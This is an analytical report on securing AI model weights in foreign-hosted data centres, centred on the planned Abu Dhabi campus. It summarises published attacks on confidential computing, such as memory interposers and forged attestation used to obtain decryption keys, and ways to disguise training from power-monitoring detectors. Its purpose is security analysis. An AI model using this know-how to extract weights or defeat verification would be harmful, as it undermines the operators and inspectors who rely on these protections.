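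An encryption key is much smaller, typically 256 bits, which the typewriter bug could have sent in 13 seconds. If the host has already copied the encrypted traffic from the fibre, the key may be all it needs to read it. A small, slow device in a data hall could therefore do great damage if it could get a key. Well-designed systems keep their keys inside chips and change them often. Laboratory attacks on protected processors are better evidence than the Moscow case of how well this protection works.

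Bugging the typewriters also worked because they handled text before anyone encrypted it. The NSA's technicians had expected to find a bug in the code machines. In a data hall, the equivalent target is the processor and its memory, where the model has to be readable to run, rather than the cables that carry encrypted traffic between buildings. The Soviets bugged many typewriters because they did not know which would handle secrets. A listener in a data hall may not have to find a particular machine, because a single rack of current AI chips has enough memory to hold a complete 1-terabyte model.

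The offices attached to a data centre are much more like an embassy. People there discuss faults, customers and access rules, write on whiteboards and complain about their managers. Hyde's point about recruitment applies fully to them. The operator can do most of its sensitive administration from another country, but it will still have some staff on site, and the host may have built the rooms where they eat and talk.

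## Experiments on what physical access and proximity reveal

Confidential computing is a set of processor features meant to protect data while a computer is using it, when ordinary encryption no longer helps. In 2025 two groups of university researchers defeated it on cloud-type servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, but they had physical access to the inside of the servers. Other researchers have studied what a data centre's electricity use reveals. A host can measure electricity use without entering the data hall, but it learns much less that way.

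### Encrypted memory and signed reports

On an ordinary server, the operating system and whoever administers it can read everything in memory. A processor with confidential computing encrypts part of the memory using keys that stay inside the chip. Intel's SGX protects a single program, and its TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others). AMD's version is SEV-SNP. A customer who uses these features should not have to trust the cloud company's staff or software.

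Most AI computing happens on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the GPU and the main processor and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *CloakLM* (2026) reports that a model's weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's own memory because the GPU reads them constantly and encryption would slow it too much. The GPU instead controls which software may read that memory.

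Confidential computing also includes remote attestation, which Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*. The processor records what software it has loaded and signs the record with a key derived from a secret in the chip. A certificate from the chipmaker shows that the key belongs to a genuine processor. The customer checks the signed record and the certificate before trusting the machine. An AI company could send encrypted weights to a data centre abroad and release the decryption key only to a machine that passed these checks.

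An attestation report does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. Intel and AMD both exclude attacks that involve attaching hardware to the memory from their threat models, and leave the customer to find a cloud company with a secure building. At a US-run data centre abroad, the host may have built the building and may guard it.

### Hardware between the processor and the memory

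The three main 2025 attacks all used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and exploited the same weakness. When an Intel or AMD server processor writes the same data to the same memory address, it produces the same encrypted text until the key changes, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values without breaking the encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers avoided this, but that Intel gave up that protection to increase the memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

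| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, which newer servers use |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | A key for signing false reports | Protected memory contents on Intel; false reports on AMD | A key for signing false reports on Intel; signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD |
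| Chipmakers' reply | Intel: out of scope | Intel: out of scope, though a setting on newer chips can help | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |

The WireTap attack reads the traffic between processor and memory without altering it. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted keys from this traffic. It took them under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They then used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret value that protects it. Blockchains of this kind are easy targets because anyone can join with a server at home, whereas data halls restrict who may enter.

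Battering RAM interferes with the signals so that the processor's requests reach memory that should be off limits. According to Keysight (2025), which sells electronic test equipment, it let the researchers read and write protected memory on Intel machines and falsify attestation on AMD machines. SecurityWeek reported that the same team's BadRAM attack of 2024 used $10 of equipment, and that the chipmakers responded with software fixes, which Battering RAM gets around.

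KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the team works, says the attack needs only limited access to a server's main board and leaves no trace. It suggests the attack could come from maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, but the researchers give no example of anyone using it in a working data centre.

TEE.fail extended the listening attack to newer servers. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but they used second-hand equipment. The attack extracted the key from Intel machines that had the latest security updates. On AMD's newest processors, a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software did not stop someone from listening to the memory itself. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack that also requires control of the core of the operating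 system.

The researchers also got past Nvidia's checks without reading any GPU memory, by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They could then run AI software unprotected while the remote user received reports that the protection was in place. An AI company fooled this way would send its decryption key to an unprotected machine, and whoever controlled the machine could copy the model. The researchers demonstrated the attack on two applications, one of them a chatbot interface, and did not steal any company's weights.

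Intel said the first two attacks fell outside what its memory encryption was designed to resist, a limit it had stated in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says no mitigations are planned. Intel suggests using an integrity-checking mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but does not claim that this mode prevents eavesdropping on memory traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

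A more recent attack needs no added hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used flaws in the security software and circuits of AMD's Milan server processors, which went on sale in 2021, to extract the root secret behind the keys that sign the processors' reports. An intruder who already had extensive control of a server could presumably do this remotely, so physical security at the data centre would not prevent it. The attack applies to this one older generation of processors.

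### From the laboratory to the data hall

The researchers controlled the operating systems of the machines they attacked. In a US-run data hall the operator has that control, so a technician working for the host who fitted an interposer would still need a dishonest administrator or a software flaw. The attack is therefore harder than its price suggests, though still possible for a state that can recruit staff.

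An attacker may not need to enter the hall. A key extracted from any genuine Intel server of the right type can sign a convincing report, and anyone can buy such a server. If an AI company accepted reports from any genuine processor, the attacker could extract a key in a private laboratory and then pose as a machine in the hall. The attacker would still need an account or a position on the network from which to request the weights.

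As a defence, Sakurai proposes checking which processor a remote customer is connected to. Every processor has a unique number, and the organisation that owns the processor signs a certificate for that number. The customer checks the certificate along with the usual report. The certificate check added about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. If a server goes missing, the organisation can cancel its certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. Intel and AMD have related schemes for their own processors.

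This stops an impostor with a server bought elsewhere, but Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, including through the supply chain. A host might reach those machines at customs, as Soviet intelligence probably did with the embassy typewriters in the GUNMAN case. Sakurai suggests an organisation could reset the relevant data on each processor when it installs the machine, which would make anything extracted earlier less useful but would not remove an interposer still in the server.

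The attacks require memory modules that plug into slots, which are common in AI servers built around Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's large rack systems of 2024 and 2025 use its own Grace processor, whose memory is soldered to the board, so there is no slot for these interposers. The GPU's memory is sealed into the same package as the chip, and reaching it would take a different and probably much harder attack.

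### What electricity reveals

A utility knows how much electricity a data centre uses, but a steady load of 10 megawatts does not by itself identify an AI site, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), because hundreds of other data centres are that big. The host of a US-run data centre already knows what the building is for and can use the electricity bill to estimate how many chips it holds. The same paper puts 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, at about 1 megawatt, so a rise of 10 megawatts would suggest roughly 10,000 more chips.

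To find out what the chips are doing, someone has to measure the power much more often. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. They use more power while calculating, so the whole site's demand rises and falls with each cycle. Demand during inference has no such regular pattern because requests arrive at different times.

The best measurements come from inside the server. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a probe clamped to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 to record 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, in which the chip idled or answered users. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously for a day,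 it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson's method is meant to help inspectors enforce a future agreement on AI, and a host would find it harder to use. The detector needs clean, complete recordings of the chip's normal work, which a host with no access to the hall could not make. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When some training got into them, the detector could miss hidden training without warning. The experiment also used a model of 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

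Other researchers have obtained similar results by measuring at the chip. Kimpson describes a study in which Gargiulo and Kulp also measured a GPU's current and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the sensors built into nine types of GPU, but their detection rate fell to 43% against one kind of disguised training. *Energon* (2025) reports that language models of different sizes produced visibly different power traces on a data-centre GPU, so someone measuring at the chip might learn roughly what kind of model was running.

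Evidence at the building level comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) generated artificial power traces for a site dominated by one large training run and for the same site running inference. Their detector tracked the once-a-second rhythm in power demand even as it sped up and slowed down. It detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a 200-megawatt hall behaved like the simulated one, its demand would swing by about 40 megawatts around once a second.

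The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes adds up about 900 cycles, so it can't show the rhythm. But the host can install a faster meter, and grid operators already have instruments at some substations that report 30 or more readings a second.

| Where someone measures | Readings needed or used | Evidence | What it reveals |
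|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's supply cable | About 200,000 a second | One GPU, 23.4 hours | Whether the chip is training |
| Sensors inside the GPU | About one a second | Nine types of GPU | Whether the chip is training |
| Rack | Unknown | None in these studies | Nothing shown |
| Supply to the building | At least two a second | Simulation | Whether a large training run is under way |
| Billing meter | Typically one every 15 to 60 minutes | Ordinary utility data | Total electricity used |

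Nobody in these studies identified training from a real data centre's utility meter. Real buildings also have equipment that the simulation leaves out or simplifies. Kimpson and colleagues assume the power supplies pass on swings in demand unchanged, and acknowledge that a large enough battery would hide them. Operators already have a reason to smooth their demand, because such swings can disturb the grid. Other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

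In the simulation, the best way for an operator without a battery to hide its training was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a full day. In small tests, training that way took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

None of these studies recovered model weights, a customer's question or an encryption key from the power supply. A meter on the building taking 20 readings a second at 16 bits each would need almost 800 years to collect a terabyte, even if every bit carried part of the model. A host could more realistically learn when a training run starts and stops, which might help it choose when to cut the power or make a demand.

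### When the landlord chooses the neighbours

In many data centres, several companies rent space in one building and share its electricity, cooling and network connections, an arrangement called colocation. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, published on the national-security site Lawfare, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that colocation gives Chinese companies an easy way to spy on American ones. They write that a tenant could plant a device nearby or swap a component, and that landlords rarely disclose who the other tenants are.

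Their evidence is mostly about how common sharing is. They say colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. They also say Chinese and American companies are looking for space in the same Southeast Asian markets, where very little is available. They describe no case in which a tenant stole model weights from a neighbour. Their example of a spying risk, a Chinese-owned facility that American officials shut down in 2024, concerned a nearby missile base in Wyoming, not other tenants.

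The conjecture is still partly reasonable. Short-term contractors do work on servers, and the 2025 attacks show what one of them could do with an open machine and help from inside the operator's systems. But those attacks required putting interposers into the memory slots, so being at the next rack would not help an attacker unless the locks were poor.

In *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (2018), Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren showed, in a small test data centre with ordinary servers, that a tenant could track the power use of others on the same electrical circuit. It could do this from tiny disturbances in the voltage at its own supply, without touching their equipment. They were concerned that an attacker could time a surge to overload the shared circuit. No one has shown that the same measurement would reveal which AI model a neighbour was running.

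The landlord is in a stronger position than any tenant because it chooses the neighbours, hires the contractors and often keeps spare keys. A host that owns the building can rent the adjoining room to a company it controls. Shah and Feldman advise companies handling frontier AI to know, at a minimum, who their neighbours are. An operator could also ask for a veto over new tenants on the same floor or circuit. Renting the whole building would be safer still. A very large American operator could realistically do this, but it is less realistic for an AI company that needs a few racks in a crowded market.

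### Inside the hall or outside it

The experiments that exposed keys or memory contents all required access to a server or control of its software. Researchers limited to what a host could measure from outside the data centre have so far managed only to detect training, and only in simulation.

| Method | Where someone has to be | How far researchers have got |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer in the memory slots | At an open server, in the hall or before delivery | Worked on real servers in laboratories |
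| Key from a server bought elsewhere | Anywhere, if the company accepts any genuine processor | Fooled real applications |
| Software attack on AMD's Milan processors | Logged in, probably with extensive control | Worked on one older generation |
| Probe on a GPU's supply cable | Inside the server | Worked on single GPUs |
| Meter in a rack's power unit | In the hall, or supplying the power unit | Not tested in these studies |
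| Voltage on a shared circuit | In a neighbouring space | Worked with ordinary servers |
| Fast meter on the building's supply | On the host's side | Simulated |

The meter in the rack's power unit is the hardest to classify, because it is inside the hall but a host company may have supplied it.

### Cages, cameras and chips that keep their secrets

A locked cage around the racks keeps out other tenants and casual visitors, but it does little to stop a landlord with a key and nothing to stop the host from taking readings from a meter on its own side. Cameras offer more protection, especially if the operator's own staff watch them from another country. But a three-minute attack leaves little time to respond, and someone watching on a screen might mistake fitting an interposer for replacing faulty memory.

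Removing a memory module also gives the operator a warning, because a technician normally has to switch the server off first. But servers often fail for ordinary reasons. A 200-megawatt hall filled with eight-GPU servers drawing 14 kilowatts each would have about 14,000 of them. If 1% needed opening each month, technicians would open nearly five a day. At that rate, it would be practical for the operator to withhold the weights from any opened server until a second trusted person had inspected it.

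Seals and switches that detect an open case can show which servers need checking. Banks keep payment keys in hardware security modules, some of which have a fine mesh inside the casing and erase the keys if anyone cuts it. A similar module could hold the keys to encrypted weights. This would protect the weights in storage, but the GPUs would still have to hold the decrypted model while running it. Enclosing the GPUs in such a mesh is harder because each gives off around a kilowatt of heat and needs coolant flowing past it.

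Security specialists see this as unfinished work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranked using confidential computing to protect key AI components fourth in importance and developing a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, although RAND arranged an independent review.

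Another approach is to keep the weights on the processor, so that there is no separate memory to tap. Cerebras, an American chip company, makes a processor the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of memory on the same piece of silicon. It designed the chip for speed. A 1-terabyte model would need 23 of them. The weights would still have to be loaded from outside, so the chip would also need to decrypt them internally and prevent them from being sent out again.

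The host can trigger hardware that erases its secrets, a drawback it shares with machines set to wipe their keys when the fibre goes down. A fire inspection or a long power cut could be enough. The operator could send the keys again from abroad, but it would first have to make sure that nobody had touched the machines, and for that the host would have to let its inspectors in.

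## The Abu Dhabi AI campus, where one state holds every layer

In May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Emirati state companies and a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls would provide almost everything outside the servers. By comparison, Cuba controlled the water at Guantánamo, and Turkey controlled the mains electricity and the airspace at Incirlik.

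According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company, will build the 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometre) campus and operate it with several American companies. Only American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing capacity. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Its partners said in May 2025 that G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Under that plan, US companies would run its halls even if G42 owned much of the equipment in them.

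### Landlord, builder and utility

| Layer | Who holds it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Probably the Abu Dhabi government or G42 | Title; terms of any lease |
| Buildings | Khazna, a G42 company | Who inspects the work; what access Khazna keeps afterwards |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Who pays when the halls stand idle |
| Administration of the servers | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | How they divide the work |
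| Electricity supply | EWEC, a state company | Price; priority in a shortage; who signs the supply contract |
| New gas plant and power lines | TAQA, a state-controlled company | How much backup the halls have |
| Fibre | Probably e& and du, both majority state-owned | Routes |
| Outer fence and guards | Unknown | Who employs the guards and who commands them |
| Air defence | UAE forces, with American troops at a nearby base | Whether anyone has promised to cover the campus |

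Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. He also chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. An American operator in a dispute with G42, its landlord, might therefore have to appeal to Sheikh Tahnoun himself. G42 has outside shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. The seat gives Microsoft some view of G42's decisions, but OpenAI could hardly rely on a competitor to represent its interests.

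Khazna said in October 2025 that it was working on the first of five phases, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*. G42 said factories had started making key modular components, which are as hard to inspect on arrival as the precast concrete was in Moscow. Khazna is also delivering a 200-megawatt expansion for Microsoft, according to Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026*, so Microsoft and OpenAI would have the same landlord.

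The land is the least documented layer, and public accounts differ even on its size. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives 19.2 square kilometres, about a quarter less than the official announcement. The lease terms matter because they can let the landlord enter for inspections, approve alterations or end the agreement in an emergency. An operator's lawyers will have read those terms, but outsiders cannot tell how strong a position they give the operator.

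The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) is the only company that buys and supplies electricity in bulk in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, and it directs the power system hour by hour. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra*, a press release from December 2025, describes EWEC as part of ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state holding company. TAQA will build, own and run Al Dhafra, a 1-gigawatt gas plant to supply data centres, and sell its output to EWEC for 24 years. A TAQA subsidiary will build the grid links.

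Two Chinese state banks, ICBC and the Agricultural Bank of China, are among the plant's lenders, along with HSBC, Standard Chartered and several Gulf banks. Lenders have no access to a power station's controls and are mainly interested in repayment, so this connection is much weaker than running part of a grid.

An operator in Abu Dhabi can't choose among electricity suppliers. Large American technology companies often buy electricity directly from wind or solar farms at home, but Chambers explains that Gulf rules generally do not allow this. Most of the region's governments also prohibit sending power across the public grid from one generator to one chosen customer. An operator can instead generate power on site, but it needs a "self-supply" licence from the same government. Large industrial sites can generate their own power. Emirates Global Aluminium, a state-owned producer, built 3.1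 gigawatts of generation at one smelter, though it has now agreed to sell those plants to a joint venture that includes TAQA.

The gas turbines reported for the Stargate UAE site are probably those of TAQA's plant. Aigazine's *OpenAI building UAE AI site with 1GW power capacity* relays a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that four Ansaldo gas turbines on the site will produce about 1 gigawatt in the desert heat. MEED's *Taqa and Ewec sign Dhafra OCGT and grid contracts* (2025) names Ansaldo as the turbine supplier for TAQA's plant, which has the same output. If the turbines are the same, the state would own the power station beside the halls, and having it nearby would not help the operator in a dispute.

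### A quarter of the country's electricity

The first 200 megawatts would be a small load for the UAE, but the full campus would be a very large one. The table's figures are based on each stage drawing its full rated power all year, and they exclude cooling. National demand was 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, a figure Chambers takes from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Abu Dhabi's installed capacity of 25 gigawatts comes from The National's *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026).

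| Stage | Electricity a year | Share of UAE demand in 2025 | Share of Abu Dhabi's installed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 1.8 TWh | 1% | 0.8% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 8.8 TWh | 5% | 4% |
| Full campus, 5 gigawatts | 43.8 TWh | 25% | 20% |

Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, also puts the full campus at about a quarter of current demand.

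Wood Mackenzie does not seem to expect the campus to grow that fast. It forecasts that the UAE's data centres together will use a little over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 3 in 2025. Stargate UAE alone would use more than that if it were complete and heavily used. Chambers allows for higher growth, which might need more gas turbines.

Besides the gas plant, EWEC and the state-owned developer Masdar are building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, enough to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night. Both projects are due in 2027, according to the energy newsletter MEES. If the first halls open before then, they will have to run on the existing grid or on temporary generators. Together the two projects would supply 2 gigawatts, enough for Stargate UAE but well short of the 5 gigawatts planned for the campus.

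### Whether the first 200 megawatts is running

By early December 2026 there was no public report that the campus's first phase was online. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that the first chips had arrived and that 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A promotional article in June, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), forecast the first phase for the third quarter. In late October, Zanon described its progress as unclear.

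Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on 18 November, lists the site's current power as zero. But Epoch's latest satellite image is a year older than that update, so the zero is not necessarily based on a recent observation. The image showed two partly built halls. Epoch projected that both would be operating by December 2026 and that the full gigawatt would follow around January 2028.

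Officials have also given a higher figure for the first phase. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that 500 megawatts would come online before the end of the year. That figure might include other buildings, but the report does not explain it, and Epoch's two halls would not provide that much capacity. The 200-megawatt figure has much better support. According to Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE*, those 200 megawatts are also the only part for which G42 has given a firm date, although Khazna's chief executive has said he hopes to finish the whole cluster within three years.

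Cost estimates vary for a similar reason. Cabral reports the AI minister's figure of more than $30 billion for the 5-gigawatt project, while Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the first gigawatt. Epoch estimates that gigawatt at $37.9 billion, mostly for computing equipment, so $30 billion would be far too little for five.

OpenAI's models already run on chips elsewhere in the UAE. Abu Dhabi's government and its state oil company, ADNOC, signed agreements in November 2026 to use them.

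### From one campus to several

Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE was quietly changing the plan because of the war with Iran, in which drones had damaged two Amazon data centres in the country. Its six sources, all anonymous, included an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with added protection.

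Officials are considering building some halls underground. Two of Reuters' sources said that facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat but has mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and east. Three sources said the new designs would include interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam them. One mentioned blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

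G42 neither confirmed nor denied the changes, telling Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review". Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final plan, or what it would cost. Otaiba had said publicly in May that the UAE was reviewing its data centres and energy facilities and would "harden what needs hardening", which makes the anonymous accounts more believable.

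Iran had threatened the project by name in April, when its armed forces released a video with a map that supposedly showed Stargate UAE and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. Satellites had already photographed the half-built halls in 2025, so the UAE could not have kept the location secret for long. The base may bring better air defences, but it also gives an enemy another reason to attack the area. Zanon reports a further Iranian threat in October.

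Spreading the halls out would protect them from missiles but would not make them more independent of the host. Zanon points out that every additional site needs its own grid connection. Each would also need fibre, water, access roads and guards. With two power lines and two fibre routes per site, one site would need four connections and six would need 24. State companies would build and maintain most of these connections. A training run spread over several sites would also depend on the fibre between them.

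The new layout could even make it easier for the host to cut the power. Disconnecting 5 gigawatts at once would remove a load equal to a fifth of Abu Dhabi's capacity and might endanger the rest of the grid. Disconnecting one 500-megawatt site would be much safer, and the government could do it as a warning, leaving the other sites running and restoring the power a week later.

Sites in other emirates would involve more local authorities, which might slow any one official trying to stop them all. But EWEC already supplies electricity in bulk beyond Abu Dhabi.

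Underground halls would make covert access harder to rule out, because the builder would excavate the tunnels and install the ventilation before the operator moved in. A hall with one entrance is also easier for the host to close. Depending on their frequencies, the jammers might interfere with the satellite link an operator would want if the host cut the fibre.

The government expects to be closely involved in protecting all of this. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, its head of cyber security, said in November that operators must secure data centres "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He wanted protection to cover substations, cable routes, subsea links and "every vendor with remote access". This is sensible advice against hackers, but an American operator that runs its hall from abroad could itself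 count as a vendor with remote access. If the host regulated that access, it would gain some control over the operator's main way of locking the machines.

### What a cut would cost, and who would pay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries, including construction, chips, electricity, staff, tax, delays and 12 years of revenue. The United States and the UAE ranked as the most attractive locations, mainly because companies can build quickly there. If the war delayed projects in the UAE by a year and a half, the UAE would fall to fourth.

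The model's figure of nearly $200 million a month per 100 megawatts assumes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a site that has just reached full capacity, and mid-2026 prices and usage. Under those assumptions, cutting 200 megawatts would cost nearly $400 million a month. The loss would be smaller if the halls were half empty, or if the cut came a few years later, after newer chips had lowered the price of using Blackwells. These figures are for lost revenue, not profit, although cutting power to a hall saves little beyond its electricity bill.

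In Abu Dhabi, the company that rents out the chips and earns this revenue may not be American. Epoch thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If G42 rents them to OpenAI and the contract excuses OpenAI from paying during an outage, cutting the power would first hurt G42, which the government's own national security adviser controls. Epoch puts the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $127 million a month in depreciation, with no revenue to cover it during the outage. OpenAI would lose the computing capacity and any sales that depend on it. If OpenAI had to pay regardless, much more of the loss would fall on the American side.

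A host has more leverage after the chips arrive than before. In the model, a three-month delay before a 100-megawatt American site opens reduces its lifetime value by $178 million, while a three-month outage just after it opens would lose nearly $600 million in revenue. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only the first discounts future earnings. But a delay mostly postpones revenue, while an outage leaves the chips idle during their most valuable months. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern in mining and oil, which became known as the obsolescing bargain: a company can demand good terms before it invests, but bargaining power then shifts to the government.

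The same model shows how much an operator might concede. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American site by $441 million, which is less than the revenue it would lose in three months without power. An operator that was certain of a three-month cut would therefore do better to pay double for electricity for the life of the site. Most threats are not certain. If the operator thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the host would carry out the threat, the expected loss would be about $60 million:

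0.10 × $600 million = $60 million

That would justify accepting a price rise of about 14%, since losses in the model grow in proportion to the price. A host could therefore gain from a threat it would probably never carry out. But giving in once might invite a second demand, which gives the operator a reason to refuse even a small first demand.

### Is a single-digit share enough?

Drawing on a comparison with the oil exporters of OPEC, Phillips-Robins and colleagues claim that a host with a single-digit share of the world's supply could do real harm if it could credibly take that share offline. They do not estimate the harm, but their other figures allow a rough check.

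Epoch estimates that AI data centres will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The full campus would be just under 5% of that, Stargate UAE 1% and the first 200 megawatts 0.2%. As shares of today's smaller total, these figures would be higher. But companies and governments are spending almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, which would buy about 26 gigawatts at Epoch's cost for Stargate UAE. The first 200 megawatts would be less than 1% of that.

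Losing them would therefore barely affect the world market, but losing the full campus could matter. If there were no spare capacity and a 1% price rise cut demand by 0.5%, removing 5% of the supply would raise prices by about 10%. That elasticity is an assumption, and nobody knows how customers would respond to a sudden shortage of computing. The loss could hurt OpenAI far more than the market share suggests, since it would lose the entire cluster and have to compete with everyone else for a replacement.

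The comparison with oil also makes the threat look more attractive to the host than it is. An exporter that stops pumping still has the oil and can sell it later, perhaps at a higher price. A host that turns off a data hall permanently loses those hours of computing, and it gains from higher prices only if it owns other capacity to rent out.

The claim is reasonable for a finished campus in a tight market, but not for the two halls nearing completion. It also depends heavily on the word "credibly", because the host must be able to bear its own losses and withstand American retaliation.

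### What the Americans could withhold

Control over exports of new chips is currently Washington's most useful source of leverage. Epoch estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold about an eighth of the computing power planned for Stargate UAE. Washington can refuse to license exports of the remaining chips, but its leverage, like the operator's, will shrink as they are delivered. A host government that wanted to use the power supply for coercion would therefore have reason to wait until the cluster was full, although it would still want the next generation of chips as the old ones went out of date.

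Spare parts and model updates matter more if the host seizes a hall than if it cuts the power, because a hall without power needs neither. A host that tried to run the seized machines would lack both. If 1% of the servers failed each month and the host had no parts, about 11% would be out of action after a year. Losing parts and updates would do gradual damage, and a government that wanted only the weights might accept it.

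Services would stop much sooner, because OpenAI could presumably suspend its Abu Dhabi accounts within minutes. In November 2026 ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models in its operations, and the Abu Dhabi government launched a project with OpenAI to help officials check permit applications, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). The first pilot, which covers food imports, was already running. Losing that pilot would hardly alarm the government, but a suspension would be more serious if the AI handled ordinary permits across the emirate, as the government intends. OpenAI would also have to weigh the effect on other governments, which might conclude that it could switch off their services too.

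The UAE has a great deal of property within American reach. Its ambassador, Otaiba, put its investment in the United States at $1 trillion so far, with $1.4 trillion more to come over the next decade. Even a fraction of that would far exceed the cost of the campus. According to Reuters, the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres. It would therefore be exposed to American law and utilities much as OpenAI would be exposed to Abu Dhabi's. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly exposed through their embassies in each other's capitals, which did not prevent the bugging in Moscow but may have limited open retaliation.

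Military protection is the strongest American lever over the UAE and the hardest to use. The UAE has been under Iranian fire and needs American help with air defence. But the United States wants Al Dhafra for its own operations, and withdrawing interceptors would make American troops and an American-run data centre less safe. Withdrawal would be far out of proportion to an electricity tariff, though the threat might be believable if the UAE seized a data hall or helped a rival steal a model.

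The UAE's reputation with investors probably restrains it more in everyday disputes. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states, which had presented themselves as safe places to invest. Al Kuwaiti says the UAE wants to be the world's most trusted digital hub. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus. Using the first 200 megawatts as leverage would put the other 4,800 at risk. This restraint, too, would weaken once the campus was full of companies that had already paid for their equipment.

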